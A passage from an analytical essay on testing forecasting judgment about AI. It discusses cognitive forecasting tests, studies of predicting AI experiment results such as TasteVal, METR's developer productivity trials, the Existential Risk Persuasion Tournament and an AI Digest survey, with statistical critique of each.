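Even if the true figure were 75%, an individual's accuracy would typically differ from the test's prediction by half a standard deviation. At 45%, the difference would be about three quarters of a standard deviation. The test is good enough for choosing a group of forecasters, but less reliable for deciding which of two people to believe.

The link between the cognitive tasks and forecasting accuracy is also better evidence of skill than the headline figure. For that figure, Setti and colleagues used forecasts from the second, fourth and sixth sessions to predict accuracy in the first and seventh. All of these sessions fell within seven weeks, so many of the questions may have shared a cause, such as a spell of calm markets. Calm markets could not have improved anyone's score on a cognitive task such as the urn puzzles.

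### Past accuracy

Researchers had long known that intelligence tests help predict who will forecast well. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists several other predictors, including calibration and a habit of revising forecasts in small steps, but the best predictor is past accuracy.

In a forecasting competition that the US intelligence research agency held in 2018, once 20 questions had resolved, people's past accuracy predicted their later accuracy better than tests they had taken beforehand. One of the research teams gave its volunteers about 50 minutes of these tests before they started on 188 geopolitical questions. Among 326 active forecasters, the tests, together with age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy. After 80 questions had resolved, a model that used both the tests and past accuracy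 explained 57% of the differences on later questions, or 34% if it measured past accuracy by a simple average that ignored when people made their forecasts. The pattern was similar a year later among 547 paid participants.

Effort helped predict accuracy early on. In the 2018 season, when fewer than 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. A one-hour laboratory test can't measure whether someone will keep returning to a question for months.

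The 14% is also a reason for caution about the much higher figures for the newer test. The two studies differ in many ways; for example, the volunteers in 2018 chose which questions to answer. But one likely reason for the gap is that people who volunteer for a geopolitical forecasting competition are more alike than people who answer an advertisement on Facebook, and a test predicts less when the people taking it are more alike. Suppose AI researchers and policy specialists vary only half as much on the cognitive tests as the participants in the main study did. Under the standard correction for reduced variation, the correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41, and the share of variance explained would fall from 45% to 17%. The test would then not help much in deciding which AI researcher to listen to, even on the kind of question it was built for.

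### Why the best are hard to tell apart

Merkle and colleagues used adaptive testing to try to shorten the cognitive tests, which took 103 minutes in full. In this method, which some university entrance exams also use, each person's results determine which task comes next. Everyone starts with the task that reveals most about an average person. The computer then estimates the person's ability, chooses the remaining task that would reveal most about someone at that level, and repeats this until no tasks are left. Researchers can then see how early they could have stopped.

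The researchers tested the procedure on the existing results of 146 people from the pilot. The denominator neglect task usually came first, and it alone had a correlation of more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation was about 0.60 after half an hour and 0.67 after an hour, and hardly rose after that. The tasks came up in almost the same order for everyone, so a fixed order would probably work about as well. A fixed selection of tasks that took 17 minutes reached a correlation of 0.61.

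Adapting the order helps less than one might expect because most of the tasks have the same weakness: they reveal more about people of below-average ability than about strong ones. To see why, take a puzzle that someone has a probability *P* of solving. The information it gives about that person's ability is proportional to

*P*(1 − *P*).

The information a puzzle gives about a person's ability is 0.25 for someone with an even chance of solving it and 0.0475 for someone who succeeds 95% of the time. It would therefore take about five such puzzles to learn as much about the stronger person as one puzzle reveals about the average one. Merkle and colleagues also cap scores at the best score in the pilot, so anyone who beats that score is recorded as having only matched it.

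Harder puzzles would remove the ceiling on scores, but they would identify the best forecasters only if those people have more of the abilities the puzzles test. The best forecasters may instead differ from others in persistence, knowledge, or how they search for information.

The results for superforecasters fit this picture. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so a third did not. If superforecasters make up 2% of some population, as they did in the Good Judgment Project, then a score in the top quarter raises the chance that someone is a superforecaster only to about

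0.02 × 0.67 / 0.25 = 5%.

A score in the lower three quarters reduces the chance that someone is an exceptional forecaster to just under 1%. The test is therefore much better for ruling people out than for finding exceptional ones.

The preprint also reports that the top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Superforecasters' level of skill may be far more common than the tournaments suggested. Alternatively, questions about prices and percentages a month or two ahead may do little to distinguish the best forecasters from other good ones, in which case a longer or less familiar set of questions would separate them again.

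### From general skill to AI

The Forecasting Proficiency Test meets four of the five conditions for a stand-in task reasonably well. Researchers can score it and repeat it with new dates, it separates stronger forecasters from weaker ones (though less well at the top), and its scores predict accuracy on other occasions, at least over a few weeks. The fifth condition is that the task predicts the target judgment, and the evidence for that covers only general questions that resolve within a few months.

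Researchers could begin to extend this work to AI by giving the test to people who enter a tournament on AI questions and seeing whether high scorers forecast better. The figures above don't show whether they would, because the main study's results pool all its topics, of which technology was only one.

The skills probably carry over to some extent. For example, a person who overreacts to every red ball will probably also overreact to every new AI model. In the preprint, sensitivity to base rates (how often something happens in similar cases) and skill at updating each predict accuracy, even among people of equal general intelligence.

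In the urn task, everyone can see that a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from one urn as from the other. When people judge AI, they disagree about this kind of ratio. Suppose two people both give transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then an AI system proves a famous theorem. One thinks the proof was three times as likely to happen if transformative AI is near, and should move to 43%. The other thinks it was only 1.1 times as likely, and should move to 22%. If they do, both have updated correctly and would get full marks on the urn task. Results on the task can be used to identify people who reason badly from their own assumptions, but not to determine which of these two has the better assumption.

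The forecasting questions are similarly limited because they concern quantities with a recorded history, and the scoring measures errors against each quantity's past variation. Someone who extends recent trends and allows for the usual variation will tend to do well. A central difficulty in judging transformative AI is knowing whether past variation is still a guide, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

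The simulated worlds that Karger and colleagues proposed could test that more directly. Forecasters would work with some climate models that stay close to long-term trends and others that allow exponential change, and would do parallel exercises on pandemics and nuclear deterrence. They would also practise judging probabilities below 1%. Simulation is attractive because it can give researchers a correct probability to score against. In a simple game such as Battleship, where players guess where ships are hidden on a grid, a computer can count the arrangements that fit the hits and misses so far and work out the chance that any square contains a ship. Researchers could then score a player who says 1% against that figure, as they do with urns.

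Karger and colleagues described their plan as an ambitious research programme, larger than a US intelligence project on counterfactual forecasting that had cost tens of millions of dollars. They also warned that a century of research has shown that training rarely carries over from one subject to another, even when the two differ only superficially. Researchers would therefore need to check whether people who score high in a simulated world also forecast real events well, as they have done with the urn task for events a month or two away.

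## Predicting the results of AI experiments

Skill at judging other subjects may not carry over to AI, but a test for judges of AI futures might partly avoid this problem by asking about AI itself. Experiments are a good source of questions. A researcher can train a small AI model and measure how well it works within hours or days, so a test can include hundreds of questions instead of relying on a single outcome. People also can't look up the result of a new experiment before someone has run it.

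Predicting the results of AI experiments is part of what AI researchers call research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and drawing conclusions from results. Research taste corresponds to skill at choosing the next move in chess.

### Which of two ideas worked better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made from published papers. Each item describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to give answers that its makers tried to block, and lists the benchmarks (standard tests) on which the paper compared them. The task is to say which method did better on more of the benchmarks. The team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and had computer science students check the rest against the original papers. This left 1,585 checked pairs for testing,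 and the team used another 6,000 to train an AI system.

To see how well people do, they took 45 pairs from research on language processing, spread over five topics such as reasoning and efficiency. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic, so each judged between 6 and 12 pairs. About two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair.

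The five researchers' majority vote picked the better method on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues also calculated a more generous score of 27 pairs (60.0%), which counts only the best researcher on each topic. Their AI system got 29 right (64.4%). It combined the language model GPT-4.1, which they had trained further on the results of older experiments, with a tool that searched earlier papers.

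### What 45 pairs can show

Wen and colleagues write that their system beat the experts by a large margin, but 45 pairs are too few to be sure of that. If someone gets a share *p* of *N* pairs right, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For the majority vote this is √(0.489 × 0.511/45) = 0.075. The usual margin of error is about twice that, or 15 percentage points either way. The majority's long-run accuracy on pairs like these could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 64%, and the system's from 50% to 78%.

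The system's lead is seven pairs. The strength of this evidence depends on how many pairs only one side got right. If there were 12 or fewer, the lead would be at least two standard errors. If the two sides made unrelated mistakes, there would be about 23, and the lead would be only 1.5 standard errors. So the system is probably better than the majority of researchers, but luck could still explain the difference.

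The figure of 60% for the best researchers is even weaker evidence of skill. Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic using the same pairs on which they then scored that person, and they describe the resulting figure as a ceiling. If all 25 researchers had tossed coins, with nine pairs per topic, the luckiest of each five would have got about 69% right on average. The real researchers sometimes shared opinions, which lowers that figure a little, but probably not to 60%. These results are therefore no evidence that anyone in the group was better than the others.

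Majority voting usually improves accuracy because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each researcher were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority of five would be right 68% of the time. The majority was right only 48.9% of the time, almost three standard errors lower, so either the typical researcher was less than 60% accurate or the researchers tended to make the same mistakes.

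There is some evidence that the researchers shared opinions. On average, an individual researcher's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is similar to the agreement between reviewers at a leading AI conference. But each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people guessing at random would also match their majority about 69% of the time. Luck would not easily explain the difference. The researchers seem to have had common ideas about what makes a method work, but those ideas were of little use on these pairs. For instance, Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly expected mathematically complex methods to do well.

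The system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, with a margin of error of two points, so results can be partly predicted from descriptions of the methods. The team also tried the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. It got 63.6% right, but with so few pairs the margin of error is 16 points, so it could have been guessing. A larger set of unpublished ideas would be a fairer test of research taste. Researchers deciding what to do next have to choose among many ideas that will never make it into a paper, whereas published papers mostly describe methods that their authors thought had succeeded.

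The same design could identify skilled individuals if each person judged more pairs. Telling someone who is right 60% of the time from a guesser takes about 100 pairs, enough to make the expected ten-point lead twice the standard error. At nine minutes each, that is 15 hours of work. Researchers would then need a second set of 100 to see whether the same people scored highest again. This is a lot to ask of busy scientists, but less than the months the Good Judgment Project needed to find its superforecasters.

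### Predicting the size of an effect

Predicting which of two methods will perform better reveals little about a person's judgment, because a guesser is right half the time. A numerical prediction reveals more. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) collected such predictions from five AI models but tested no humans.

The team started with working solutions to eight old competition problems, including predicting taxi fares in New York and recognising dog breeds in photographs. AI models proposed changes to these solutions, implemented them and ran the new versions, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The team asked for ideas that would improve the result in half of the cases and plausible ideas that would make it worse in the other half, so that predicting an improvement would not always be a safe answer. Of 288 ideas, 269 produced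 usable results.

The predicting models saw the problem, the current program with its score, and the proposed change, then gave the new score they expected. The best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variance with the actual results. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5 also predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. For one dog-breed idea, it expected the result to get much worse, but the result got much better.

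Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. In their analysis, an actual change of 1 unit corresponds to a predicted change of 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But anyone who is unsure of the outcome should make cautious predictions, which will look too small next to the most extreme results. It is fairer to check how large the actual change was, on average, for a given prediction. Dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8. By this standard, the model slightly overestimated the changes. Researchers who score human experts on such a task would also need to compare results this way, or they would penalise people for sensible caution.

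It is also unclear how well a perfect judge could score, because the team ran each idea only once, and the same experiment can come out differently on a second run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a similar test that also included only AI models, measured this variation by running 24 experiments nine times each. On its scale, someone who always predicts that the score won't change has an error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Current models' error is about halfway between the two.

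This kind of test would be fairly easy to give to people. Bansal and colleagues have released their ideas and results, and at nine minutes per idea a person could work through the whole set in about 40 hours. Researchers who worry that participants might look up the answers could generate new ideas and test them cheaply.

### Choosing the experiments

Research taste includes judging other people's ideas, but also coming up with experiments and learning from the results. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests this broader skill. It is meant mainly to compare AI models with human experts, but its design is close to the representative tasks that Ericsson and Smith described.

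The person or model under test acts as the researcher, who receives a problem and some data and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI model checks that the description is complete and contains no programming. If it passes, a coding agent writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a chip that companies use to train AI) and reports the results without interpreting them. The researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. This continues until the researcher has used 40 hours of computing time on the chip or 120 hours have passed. A hidden set of data determines the final score, so nobody can do well just by adjusting a solution to the data they have seen.

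The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether it is working for a human or a machine. This separates taste from programming ability, much as a film of an opponent's serve lets sport scientists test anticipation without testing strokes. The separation doesn't seem to distort the results much, at least for AI, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both jobs as when it only designed the experiments.

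There are eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn required each to meet six criteria:

1. Uncontaminated: no solution exists online, and copying the solution to a similar problem won't earn a high score.
2. Saturation-resistant: the best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve.
3. Realistic: the problem resembles work at the leading AI companies.
4. Continuous: performance falls on a scale, with no pass mark.
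5. Non-trivial expert scores: within 40 hours on one chip, an expert can do far better than a naive solution.
6. Diverse: together, the problems cover a wide range of AI research.

The puzzles in the Forecasting Proficiency Test are too easy to separate the best people, and the second and fourth criteria address this problem. The third and sixth criteria resemble the two meanings of "representative", which are capturing the essence of the domain (Ericsson) and sampling a broad range of situations (Brunswik). Eight problems are still a small sample, however.

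The problems are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had decided not to use. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unsorted web text in nine languages. The coding agent trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool has over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how much poor-quality text to throw out, and which of these choices are worth testing with an experiment.

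### Skill as compute saved

TasteVal measures skill by how much computing time a researcher saves. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This unit is natural for AI companies because doubling the multiplier is worth as much as doubling the chip's speed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, under the same limits as the models. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and attempts took a median of 67 working hours. The best attempt on each problem became the expert baseline, with a multiplier of 1.

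Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 was compared with the best of two or more experts on every problem, so a typical expert would probably have been further behind.

Two features of the calculation make the lead look larger than it might otherwise. First, the expert or model with the lower final score counts as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving much earlier. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 100 after 10 hours and gets no further, while a model reaches 100 after 20 hours and ends on 101. The model gets a multiplier of 2, although the expert reached 100 first. Second, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an older model, Opus 5.0, and then convert the result into human terms. Comparing final scores directly, regardless of computing time,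 gives Opus 5.5 a much smaller lead of 14% (interval 1% to 31%).

The experts also had to get used to an unfamiliar way of working. On average, the checking model rejected more than five of their experiments per attempt, compared with fewer than one of Opus 5.5's. It rejected the experts' experiments mostly because the descriptions left out details. Rejected experiments used no computing time, and the experts learned to avoid rejections, so these probably did them little harm.

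### One attempt each

TasteVal had 24 experts and 24 human attempts, so each expert attempted only one problem. The study therefore did not measure whether any expert's superior performance is reproducible. Scores varied a lot between experts, but whoever did best on a problem may have been more skilled, known more about that topic, or had a lucky idea early on. Distinguishing between these explanations would require each expert to attempt at least two problems.

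By contrast, most of the AI models attempted all eight problems six times each. This is enough to show that some models consistently do better than others, though the gap between a model and the experts can vary enormously between problems. By Ericsson and Smith's standard, the evidence of expertise in designing AI experiments is now better for several AI models than for any of the people who took the test.

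The same 24 attempts would have given at least some evidence about individual experts if eight experts had attempted three problems each, though the test would still have been short. If experts' scores on any two problems correlated at 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for three problems and 0.77 for all eight. Having all 24 experts attempt all eight problems would cost about $1.75 million at the study's average cost per attempt and take each expert about three months of full-time work.

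The records of the attempts give limited evidence for Ericsson and Smith's second step, tracing how superior performance comes about. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied when they ran the same experiment twice, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment. The humans also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. The humans' habits are plausible signs of skill, but without repeated attempts nobody can say that the people who had them were reliably better.

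### Forecasting what AI does to people's work

Experiments can also measure how AI affects people's work, which is closer to what decision-makers want to know. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such an experiment in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools.

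Because the tasks were assigned randomly, those done without AI show how long similar tasks take when programmers can't use it. Researchers can therefore check a forecast about the effect of AI tools against a measured result, which they can't do for a forecast about the effect of a licensing law.

Thirty-four economists and 54 machine learning experts predicted how AI would affect the time programmers took to complete tasks, and were paid more the closer they came. On average, the economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and the machine learning experts by 38%. The programmers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. None of the machine learning experts had forecast a slowdown. Even after they had finished, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so people can use a tool for many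 hours without learning how it affects their speed.

All three groups erred in the same direction, and pooling their forecasts would not have helped. But we can't tell from this which of the 88 experts have good judgment, because they all answered the same single question. Ranking the machine learning experts by accuracy only sorts them from least to most optimistic about AI tools.

Part of the ranking depends on the choice of scale. One economist predicted that tasks would take 82% longer. In percentage points, this forecast was slightly further from the result than the economists' average forecast of 39% shorter. However, the team based experts' pay on the time without AI divided by the time with AI. On that scale, the forecast of 82% longer was much closer than the average and would have earned about $46 of a possible $50, compared with $18 for the average.

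The programmers were much better at comparing tasks than at judging AI's overall effect. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between how long the programmers expected a task to take and how long it took. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings. A second METR trial, which began in August 2025, shows a similar pattern. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted large savings. People can be good at saying where AI will help most and still be wrong about whether it helps on average. A test made up only of comparisons, such as choosing the better of two methods, would miss errors about overall levels, and questions about when transformative AI will arrive depend heavily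 on those levels.

METR (2026) reports that in its second trial, AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for 47 new participants (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for that reason, so the trial missed the work on which they expected AI to help most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse.

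The second trial shows how quickly such a test can go out of date, but it doesn't vindicate the experts, because their forecasts were about the tools of early 2025. An expert who said "20% faster" both times would have been far off in the first trial and close to the estimate for the returning programmers in the second. The expert's score could change because of the date, even if their general view of AI stayed the same.

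### From experiments to AI futures

Even if researchers found people who reliably predict the results of AI experiments, they would still need a reason to trust those people's forecasts about transformative AI. One possible reason is that the arrival date of transformative AI depends on the speed of AI research, which depends partly on researchers' taste in choosing experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) argues that taste matters especially because it multiplies the value of computing power. A lab that picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. Once AI systems can do all the programming, the choice of experiments could become one of the main limits on progress.

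Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of the best AI models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. They put this trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. In about half of the original model's simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With the figures from TasteVal, this happens in 88% of simulations, and the median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

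Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that the recent trend will continue, that it also holds for much larger experiments at AI companies, and that the ability to choose good problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves equally fast. If that ability improves more slowly, the predicted dates are too early. Kokotajlo and Lifland also supported the design of TasteVal, so its scores unsurprisingly fit neatly into their model.

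This use of TasteVal shows that research taste matters for the future of AI, but not that people with good taste are good at predicting that future. One input to the AI Futures Model is a number for how skilled AI systems are at research, which anyone can look up. Similarly, a drug company's profits depend on how quickly its chemists find new compounds, but its best chemist isn't necessarily the best person to forecast those profits.

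The two kinds of judgment also differ in most other ways. TasteVal's researchers work on a fixed problem with a clear score, and they learn within hours whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two AI models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. People who judge AI futures have no agreed score and may wait decades for an answer. They have to consider how companies will compete, what governments will allow, and how workers and voters will react. Someone who is very good at selecting Zulu web text may have no particular insight into these questions.

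Failure on these tasks is also weak evidence that someone can't forecast the overall pace of AI research. A person might do that well without being able to predict which of two methods will work better, just as insurers can forecast how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The poor results of the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study are therefore more a reason to doubt confident predictions about particular methods than to dismiss the same people's views on when AI will reach a certain level.

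The tasks are most relevant to one part of the target judgment, the technical question of how fast AI will improve. Even there, researchers would have to check that skill at the tasks carries over to forecasting progress. They could have AI researchers each judge 100 pairs of methods and then forecast the field's progress over the next year, for example the best scores on major benchmarks, which forecasting tournaments already ask about. They would need to score the answers against what happened, rather than by agreement with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scores AI models' judgments of research proposals by agreement with experienced researchers, but the majority in Wen and colleagues' study shows that such agreement can be weak evidence of being right. If the best judges of experiments forecast the following year no better than their colleagues did, there would be little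 reason to expect them to forecast 2040 any better.

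## Tournaments on near-term AI questions

Forecasting tournaments can test people on the progress of AI. Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI yet, but a tournament can score forecasts of next year's best result on a mathematics benchmark, or of next year's revenue at the leading AI companies, on a known date. The reasoning for using these forecasts as a stand-in is that transformative AI, if it comes, will develop out of the AI of the next few years, so people who understand where AI is heading should predict the next steps sooner than others. Unlike puzzles about urns, these questions are about AI, and they can cover companies, governments and the public, which experiments on small models can't.

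Someone can forecast next year's scores by extending a trend line and still be wrong about the long run, which is a weakness of these tournaments. A tournament can at least show whether the same people keep doing better on near-term questions, and whether those people share a view about the long run.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were domain experts on threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, both groups have a distinctive claim to knowledge about the future. They argued for four months without changing each other's minds.

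*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The 172 questions covered dates from 2024 to 2100. Because the distant outcomes would come too late to score, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

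By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

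The questions did separate the participants from educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of that gap may reflect effort, since the participants had months to work on their answers. But a test that only makes this distinction is little help in choosing between two committed forecasters.

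Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, someone who has studied nuclear weapons for decades has almost no advantage over someone who always expects another ordinary year. A score that pools all 38 questions therefore favors forecasters who expect little change, even though that assumption would have been badly wrong on AI benchmarks.

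Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which would put it at about the 84th percentile of the field. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

### Four surprises with a common cause

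Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
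| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, and it is tempting to conclude that knowledge of AI beats general forecasting skill when the subject is AI. To see how strong the evidence is, treat each group as one forecaster. On MATH, the experts gave the actual outcome 21.4/9.3 = 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives

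2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

If the outcomes were independent, someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who expected rapid improvement, for good reasons or bad, would have done well on every question. If the four outcomes are counted as a single event, the ratio is only about 24.6/9.7, or 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is between these two, probably nearer the lower one.

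Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would only show that the experts predicted those three years better. To show that their advantage lasts, researchers would need to see the same experts do better in a period when AI progressed more slowly than most forecasters expected. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish good judgment from a fixed tendency to expect progress.

The climate questions suggest that this tendency may explain much of the experts' lead on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their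 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, so these results don't show that any one person was indiscriminately optimistic, but they do show that the experts could have led on AI without having better insight into it.

Forecasters had been surprised in the same way before. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of benchmark scores for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on a robustness benchmark, which measures how well image recognition resists deliberate interference. The MATH result came out as the XPT was starting, but XPT participants still underestimated the progress that followed.

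### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

Participants in the XPT forecast both near-term events and catastrophes by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether more accurate forecasters viewed long-run risk differently. Its researchers divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' median risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

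Accuracy on near-term questions may have no link to views about catastrophe, so people who are good at forecasting benchmark scores and energy prices may differ about catastrophe as much as everyone else does. Alternatively, 38 questions may have been too few to identify the good forecasters. The score may also have been a poor measure of skill because it pooled unrelated subjects and many of its questions rewarded people just for expecting no change. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

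A noisy score hides a real link in a predictable way. If beliefs are measured without error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

If the true correlation between skill and belief in high AI risk is 0.3 and the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is 0.19. With 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a study would find a statistically significant link about two times in three. With a reliability of 0.1, the expected correlation falls to 0.09, and the study would find the link only about one time in five. The study would very likely detect a true correlation of 0.6 unless the score was almost entirely noise. The XPT's result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link but weak evidence against a modest one.

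Researchers could narrow this down with the data they have by splitting the 38 questions into halves and ranking the participants on each half. If the two rankings agree and the correlation with beliefs is still zero, the most likely explanation is that there is no link. If the rankings hardly agree, the score is too noisy to tell. Ranking people separately on AI and on climate would show whether pooling the subjects hides skill in each, though each ranking would then use very few questions.

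More questions resolve in 2030, which will allow the first comparison between accuracy over two or three years and accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. Relying on Bostrom's statement avoids the need for an agreed definition, but it means the question also tests how well people can predict what he will say.

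Near-term accuracy could still be a useful guide to the long run even if its correlation with estimated risk were zero. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%, skilled forecasters give answers between 3% and 8%, and unskilled ones give anything from 0.1% to 50%. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, the two groups can have the same median and the correlation can be zero, although the skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how widely the estimates spread within each quarter of the accuracy ranking. Close agreement among the most accurate people would suggest that they know something, unless they had merely learned the same habits. For now, the null result means that the XPT's near-term scores can't be used to settle the dispute between people who fear AI and people who don't.

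### The AI Digest survey

The XPT had few questions on AI. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked only about AI, and all its questions could be resolved within about a year. From late 2024, people could forecast the values of 11 measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers of 421 forecasters. Most of them found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

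| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
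| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were good on most of the benchmarks but poor on AI's effects in the world. Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the faster growth rates that forecasters mentioned (a tripling in a year) would have led to only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could extrapolate from published benchmark results, but they had much less evidence for revenue and public opinion. The target judgment depends on both kinds of question, and benchmark questions are easier both to forecast and to write.

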